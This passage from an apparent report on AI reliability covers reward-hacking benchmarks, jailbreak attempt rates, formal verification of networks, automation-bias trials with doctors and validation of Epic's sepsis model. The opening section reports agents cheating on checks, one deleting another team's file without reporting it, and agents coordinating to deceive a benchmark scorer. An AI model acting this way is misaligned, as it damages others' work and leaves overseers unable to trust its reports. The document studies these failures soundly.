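Some failures come from *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

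| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so a single cheating run in a scenario with one variant adds 0.8 points, as much as Astra's entire score. The average also doesn't show whether an agent that scores about 4% always cheats in one scenario, like System A, or occasionally in all of them, like System B.

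These rates also don't carry over directly to daily work. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, and the scores don't include the estimate that importance sampling would need of how often similar openings occur in real jobs. Gray Swan funds the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal.

Other tests give very different rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, whereas earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The average success rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when runs with cheating were not counted as successes. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but cheating rose in four models. The 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instruction,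 so those four increases could be due to chance.

An agent's surroundings can matter as much as its instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating rate of an agent tested alone may therefore be far lower than that of the same agent in a team.

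### Do worst cases matter if nobody is attacking?

An airline could object that the Go results are irrelevant to its refund desk. The adversary needed vast numbers of practice games, and ordinary players used KataGo for years without trouble. A failure that needs an input no customer would ever write hardly affects the error rate, and the money might be better spent on fixing common mistakes. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

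Unlike a customer who sends one honest request, an attacker can also keep trying, which makes a failure much more likely. In a public Gray Swan contest in November 2026, people tried to get past models' safeguards, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. At 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

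Ordinary users can also expose a worst case. If one way of describing a cancellation reliably produces a refund, passengers will share it, and a rare input will become common even though nobody set out to attack the system. Agents can also look for weaknesses themselves. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. Any check that an agent can learn to satisfy with little effort has to withstand something like an adversary.

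A worst case can also reveal an error that affects many inputs. KataGo misjudges a whole class of positions, and the adversary only made them come up more often. The objection is therefore reasonable only for isolated, contrived inputs that neither users nor agents gain by finding. The harm from a single failure also matters. A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable for $50 refunds but not for a car's brakes.

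### Proof by interval bounds

A failed search doesn't show that no failure exists, because a better search might find one. *Formal verification* proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The simplest method carries the range through the network one calculation at a time.

Take a tiny network that applies a car's emergency brake when its output y is positive. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are two sensor readings, and it has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

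h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1

When both readings are 0.5, y is 0.9 and the car brakes. Suppose each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. This is positive, so the car brakes for every pair of readings in the range, including the infinitely many pairs that were never tested.

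| Error allowed in each reading | Lower bound from intervals | True lowest output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

With an error of 0.2, the bound is negative although the car always brakes. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which occurs only when both readings are 0.3, with the largest h₂, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.7, so the two can't occur together. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is no greater than x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.5. If x₁ is greater, then y equals 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.1, which is at least 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.1. Since y is positive in both cases, the car always brakes. With an error of 0.3, no proof is possible, because readings of x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2 make y equal −0.3 and the brake stays off.

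Each unit that might be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most of these cases. In 2017, a solver called Reluplex proved properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, though some proofs took hours. Newer verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only a narrow property, for example that one photograph keeps its label if no pixel's brightness changes by more than one or two steps out of 255. Large language models are far bigger, and their properties are harder to state because nobody has a formula that covers, for example, all reasonable ways to ask for a refund.

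### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee for larger networks by changing how they answer. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p of winning on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, the majority answer can't change for any alteration to the image smaller than

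R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. The formula follows from the hardest case, in which a straight boundary separates two labels. If 99% of noisy copies fall on one side, the original lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. Moving the original by less than that distance leaves more than half of the copies on the same side.

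The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 and has size √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical 224-by-224 image is less than one brightness step per value. Adding more noise can widen the radius, but it also hides the object and lowers p. The software estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. Running the network thousands of times per image may also be too slow for a car.

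### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that engineers wrote down. For image networks, this is usually that the label stays the same, so a network that consistently mistakes a cyclist for a signpost can satisfy it. The proof also covers only the stated range. Slightly rotating or resizing a photograph can change thousands of pixels by more than the proof allows, and VLM-RobustBench found changes of this type among the most damaging in ordinary tests.

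Many proofs also cover only one input each. If a verifier succeeds on 80 of 100 test photographs, the 80% is an average over that sample, and the next photograph needs its own proof. Verifiers also often assume exact arithmetic, whereas chips round their results. The rounding error could invalidate a proof with a lower bound of 0.0000001, though it hardly matters when the bound is 0.3.

Engineers need separate evidence for the system around the network. The brake network above works for any pair of readings within 0.2 of normal, but the proof doesn't cover a sensor that freezes, a delayed command or a worn brake. Engineers also have to prove the property again whenever they retrain the network.

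## Experiments on people who decide with unreliable AI

Many AI systems only advise, and a person makes the decision. An airline might have its AI refund agent draft a decision for a clerk to approve or change. The clerk can err by accepting a wrong draft or rejecting a right one. Checking every draft in full would take about as long as working without the agent, so the clerk has to guess when to trust it.

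### What a person can add to an AI that is usually right

Suppose the agent is right in 90% of cases and the clerk, working alone, in 80%. If the agent fails only on voucher tickets, which make up a tenth of the total, the clerk can decide those and accept every other draft. The accuracy of the two together is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

If the agent's failures are random and nothing marks them, every draft has the same 90% chance of being right. A clerk who is right 80% of the time does best by accepting every draft, even the ones they disagree with, which gives 90% accuracy. If the two make independent errors and can only approve or deny, only the agent is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and only the clerk is right in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The agent is then right in 69% of the cases where they disagree (18 / 26).

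Real failures are often partly recognisable. If the clerk overrides a share s of the wrong drafts and a share f of the right ones, accuracy is 0.9 + 0.08s − 0.18f.

| What the clerk does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overrides every wrong draft and no right ones | 98% |
| Overrides half of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones | 92.2% |
| Accepts everything | 90% |
| Overrides half of the wrong drafts and 30% of the right ones | 88.6% |
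| Ignores the agent | 80% |

Right drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a clerk who is too suspicious does more harm than good, even if they catch half of the errors. The 98% figure also depends on the clerk being as good at voucher tickets as at others. If the clerk gets only half of the voucher tickets right, the figure drops to 95%.

### Learning where an AI fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn which cases an AI gets wrong. In their game, objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. The true labels are random, so players can't get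 better at spotting defects themselves. They can make money only by learning Marvin's *error boundary*, the rule that separates the objects it gets wrong from those it gets right.

The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. Marvin failed on one combination of features in the simple version, such as red squares, and on two in the complex version, such as red squares and small circles. Players earned more with the simple rule and generally earned less as the number of visible features rose. Even simple rules took time to learn. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override the small red ones, kept losing money on the small blue ones, and worked out the full rule only after about 45 rounds.

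Bansal and colleagues then made the errors partly random. In three versions, Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. The share of players who chose correctly rose with practice and eventually reached 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50% throughout.

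The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin never failed outside the rule, accepting its label there earned 4 cents every time. In the fourth version, accepting it earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and a player could easily miss that small gain among occasional 16-cent losses. Dropping the lowest scorers probably also makes the remaining players look like better learners than most people are. Still, the experiment supports the arithmetic above, because players benefited from Marvin when its failures always followed a clear rule and struggled when errors could turn up anywhere.

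#### Updates that break what people have learned

A developer can make this knowledge useless by improving the AI's overall accuracy. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), by the same researchers, describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it with those patients.

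An experiment tested the idea with 150 rounds of the Marvin game. After round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new kinds of error. For a third group, it moved, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Updates that added no new errors improved the results, but the third group did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the boundary again.

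Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

If the old agent was right on 90 requests and the new one is right on 85 of those, C is 85/90, or 0.94, however many other requests the new agent gets right. System B, the invented system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, would score 0.9 when compared with itself, because it fails a tenth of the tasks it solved in the previous run. System A, which always fails the same tasks, would score 1.

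Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee high compatibility. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was better at ranking cases by risk in all six comparisons, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates multiply the training data by 25, so these scores may be worse than usual. The researchers also tried adding a penalty during training for errors on examples that the old model got right. At first this raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to its maximum could reduce accuracy much more.

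### Complacency when automation is constant

An older experiment complicates these results, which make unpredictable failures look worse in every way. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

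After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using the one with alternating reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues call this *complacency*. Changes in the routine's performance seem to have kept people watching it. When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared, and people caught failures very efficiently with either routine. So complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do, as a refund clerk usually does.

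A steady AI helps people learn where it makes errors, but it can also make them worse at checking for those errors. The two sets of experiments measured these problems separately. Marvin's players had only one task and saw the result of every choice immediately, so their problem was knowing where the errors were. The simulator pilots had to keep checking for errors while they handled three tasks.

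An operator who catches a larger share of failures can still miss more of them. Suppose an AI fails in 2% of cases and a complacent operator catches 30% of the failures, so 1.4% of cases go wrong. If a second AI fails in 10% of cases on average, but its varying performance keeps the operator alert enough to catch 80% of the failures, 2% of cases go wrong and the operator has worked harder. The 1993 result is a good reason not to assume that people will watch a dependable machine carefully, but it does little to justify making the machine erratic. An airline might keep its clerks alert by mixing a few deliberately wrong drafts into the queue, though none of these experiments tested that.

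Later studies of language models suggest that visible inconsistency makes people more wary, but not always more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. People relied less on Theta's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three may have differed in other ways. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), inconsistent answers lowered people's average confidence from 5.24 to 4.68 and their rating of the model's reasoning from 5.42 to 4.20, but did not reliably change their accuracy.

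People can also trust consistent answers too much. In interviews for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some users who saw ten answers to the same prompt took agreement among them as a sign that the answer was right. Agreement is a useful sign for a system like B, but not for one like A, which repeats its errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of failure, and the evidence is still limited.

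### Loss of trust after visible errors

People use an AI less when they see it make errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* by asking 577 American adults to bid money for the chance to use a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Before bidding, each person watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Those who got to use the tool would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

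| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a turn at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate that each group had seen. Bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20 cents, so people adjusted in the right direction but far too little. They undervalued the good tool much more than the poor one. Some of that caution was reasonable, since they had to write their own instructions and might have expected to do it badly.

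Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could be chance. An error can also damage trust in unrelated products. In the four experiments of *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), people who saw one AI fail lowered their expectations of other AI systems more than people who saw a comparable human error lowered their expectations of other humans.

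People who lose trust in an AI can end up rejecting its good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of 1,592 trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they were not similarly willing to take correct advice.

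In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from a correct AI, but 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong answer. They were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Teams that were good at answering questions were not especially good at using AI. Teams of middling skill worked best with it, because some strong teams ignored it too often and some weak ones trusted it too much.

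### Trials with professionals

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The clearest recent test with doctors is a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

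| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis wrong | 9.5% | 23.9% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. The harm on the three altered cases must have been greater than the table suggests. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, wrong diagnoses on the altered ones rose by about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger. Training in AI did not fully protect these doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

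The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the difference could come from losing useful advice rather than receiving harmful advice. An earlier study of 572 clinicians in 13 US states included that comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how the clinicians judged the cause of acute breathing failure in written cases, first without AI and then, for most cases, with it. McKnight's Senior Living reports that accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It was 2.9 points higher than that with a standard model and 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased one.

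*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar problem among pathologists, on a smaller scale. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected an error 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, a net loss of nine right answers. Under time pressure, right answers still became wrong in about 7% of assessments, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

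#### Experience

Experience helps, though the studies disagree about how much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers told them that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports the results as the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

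| Experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, and physicians with more clinical experience were more resistant to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong advice. This may explain some of the difference.

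People who experience an AI's failures don't always learn from them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI's classification of patients and evidence of how well a treatment worked. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups of patients, and in another it worked for neither. The physicians kept trusting the AI's classification in both experiments, and in the second they did not notice that the treatment was useless. Marvin's players did much better, but they immediately lost 16 cents for each mistake.

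### Confidence signals, explanations and checks

The most encouraging result came from warnings about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models from different developers. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

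The true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the benchmark figure. The inserted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, since ChatGPT had not made them itself. If all the models are wrong in the same way, the light stays green. A model's own confidence can also fail to reveal errors. In the Princeton experiments, the confidence of some of the newest agents poorly distinguished their successes from their failures.

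A system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm to clinicians' decisions overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has. Whether withholding advice is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a condition than to treat a healthy patient.

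Explanations of AI advice have had mixed effects. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, explained advice raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, laypeople gain on average when the AI is right more than 62% of the time, even though each error has a larger effect than each correct answer. Among the American clinicians, explanations reduced the loss from biased advice from 11.3 points to 9.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that an account of the AI's reasoning helped physicians identify and correct its errors. Explanations probably help mainly when readers know enough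 to find the faulty step. The contestants in *AI, Take the Wheel* often judged answers more by surface features, such as quotations, than by whether the reasoning was coherent.

Giving people a way to check an AI's answer seems more useful than giving them an argument for it. Kim and colleagues found that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and somewhat increased reliance on right ones. These trials give less support for forcing people to check. The pathologists had to commit to their own estimate before they saw the AI's, a common form of forced checking, and still gave up 38 right answers. The study had no group that saw the AI's estimate first, so it is unclear whether committing first prevented other errors.

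### From the laboratory to work

Much of the laboratory evidence on automation bias comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The trials with doctors are closer to real work, but they used written cases, so the doctors could not re-examine the patient or ask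 a colleague.

The frequency of errors also differs. Half of the cases in the two ChatGPT trials contained a serious error, as did 30% of the later mammograms. If a real system gave seriously wrong advice in one case out of 20, and doctors reacted as they did in the first trial, there would be about 1.4 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 cases instead of 14. But doctors might react differently when errors are this rare, because they would have fewer chances to become suspicious and may hardly read the advice after 19 good answers in a row.

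## Studies of deployed systems at new sites

In the trials with doctors, researchers wrote the cases and chose the errors, but a hospital that buys an AI system controls neither. Its patients, scanners and routines differ from those at the hospitals where the developer built the system, and any of these differences can lower the system's accuracy. In *external validation*, evaluators measure this loss by running the unchanged system on cases from a place, population or device that the developer didn't use to build it, and comparing the results with the developer's figures.

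To test a refund agent developed by another airline, an airline could run it in *silent mode* for a month. The agent would record a decision on every request without showing it to anyone, while clerks handled the requests as usual. Experienced staff would then work out the right decision for each request without seeing the agent's, and the airline would count how often the two matched.

### The Epic sepsis model

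Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model meant to warn of it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers had tested it properly.

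In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They measured accuracy by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

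The team used an alert threshold of 6, with these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case.

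The model made both kinds of error because the scores of patients with and without sepsis overlapped heavily. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The first and last rows below are estimates that assume normally distributed scores with the same spread in both groups. Under this assumption, the model would catch 31% of cases at the threshold actually used, close to the observed 33%.

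| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, to halve the false alerts | about 470 | about 2,080 | about 3,060 |
| 6, as tested | 843 | 1,709 | 6,128 |
| Lower, to catch 80% of cases | about 2,040 | about 510 | about 23,000 |

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. That is true, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. Only a model that better separates patients with the condition from those without it can reduce both kinds of error at the same time. On the same assumption, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 would have caught about 59% of cases with the same number of false alerts.

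Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had often acted without it. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts, including false ones. Of the patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway.

### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct answer. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after staff had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The drop from Epic's range to 0.63 therefore reflects the change in definitions as well as the model's move to a new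 hospital.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. A later study of 77,582 stays at Michigan tested how much this kind of information mattered. The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers included all scores before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised the problem. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the second result as no better than a coin toss. A model like this can look accurate in hospital records without alerting doctors to anything they haven't already noticed.

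### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced a weighted sum of patient data with a large set of small decision trees, used a clinical definition of sepsis, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Its performance also dropped much less when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

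To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
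| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row multiplies 60% by the share of cases that the model could score. Patients without a usable score had met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before standard blood count results were available, and Epic considers scores at that stage unreliable. The study's 60% therefore overstates the share of a hospital's sepsis patients that the model would catch.

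A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases it could score, and if Emory used Michigan's 14, it would get many more false alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Another test suggests that even a good AUROC can give the wrong impression of how a model performs on a ward. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston. They first gave each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest score of the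 whole stay. Measured this way, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one.

Then, for each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method is generous because it ignores false alerts that a sepsis patient set off more than eight hours before onset. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed the later, correct one. When Wong and colleagues judged individual scores, the AUROC dropped less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also calculated their averages differently.

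### Why results vary between sites

Case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital treats, probably explains a good deal of the variation between hospitals. A study of the model's first version, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. In the four-system study, the model was also weaker at the two specialist centres, where more patients developed sepsis after admission instead of arriving with it. But the four systems differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much each factor matters.

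A threshold also works differently when the mix of patients changes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of another Epic model, which predicts death within a year. Both tests used a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the model flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who survived. Among people aged 65 or older in general, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who survived.

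Differences in hospital routine can also affect how well a system works. The share of sepsis cases without a usable score was three times as high at Michigan as at Emory, and hospitals vary in how quickly they draw and process blood. A hospital with a slow laboratory might therefore benefit more from speeding up its blood tests than from retraining the model.

Differences in medical imaging equipment can change the input an AI tool receives. Some tools screen for osteoporosis by measuring how strongly bone absorbs X-rays in CT scans taken for other reasons. That measurement varies with the scanner model and the voltage of its X-ray tube, so a fixed cut-off can give the same patient different results on two machines. *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities* (2026) describes a correction, based on more than 538,000 scans, that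 made measurements comparable across 43 scanner models. Only 36% of the studies in that review included any external validation.

In a larger comparison, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) used 32 institutions on six continents to test 41 models that outline brain tumours. It scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. Two experts' outlines score about 0.83 against each other. Most models did well by that standard at most sites, but noticeably worse at several. The top-ranked model failed on some scans even from institutions that had contributed to its training data, so training on a hospital's scans doesn't guarantee that a model will work for every patient there.

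#### Predicting results at a hospital nobody has tested

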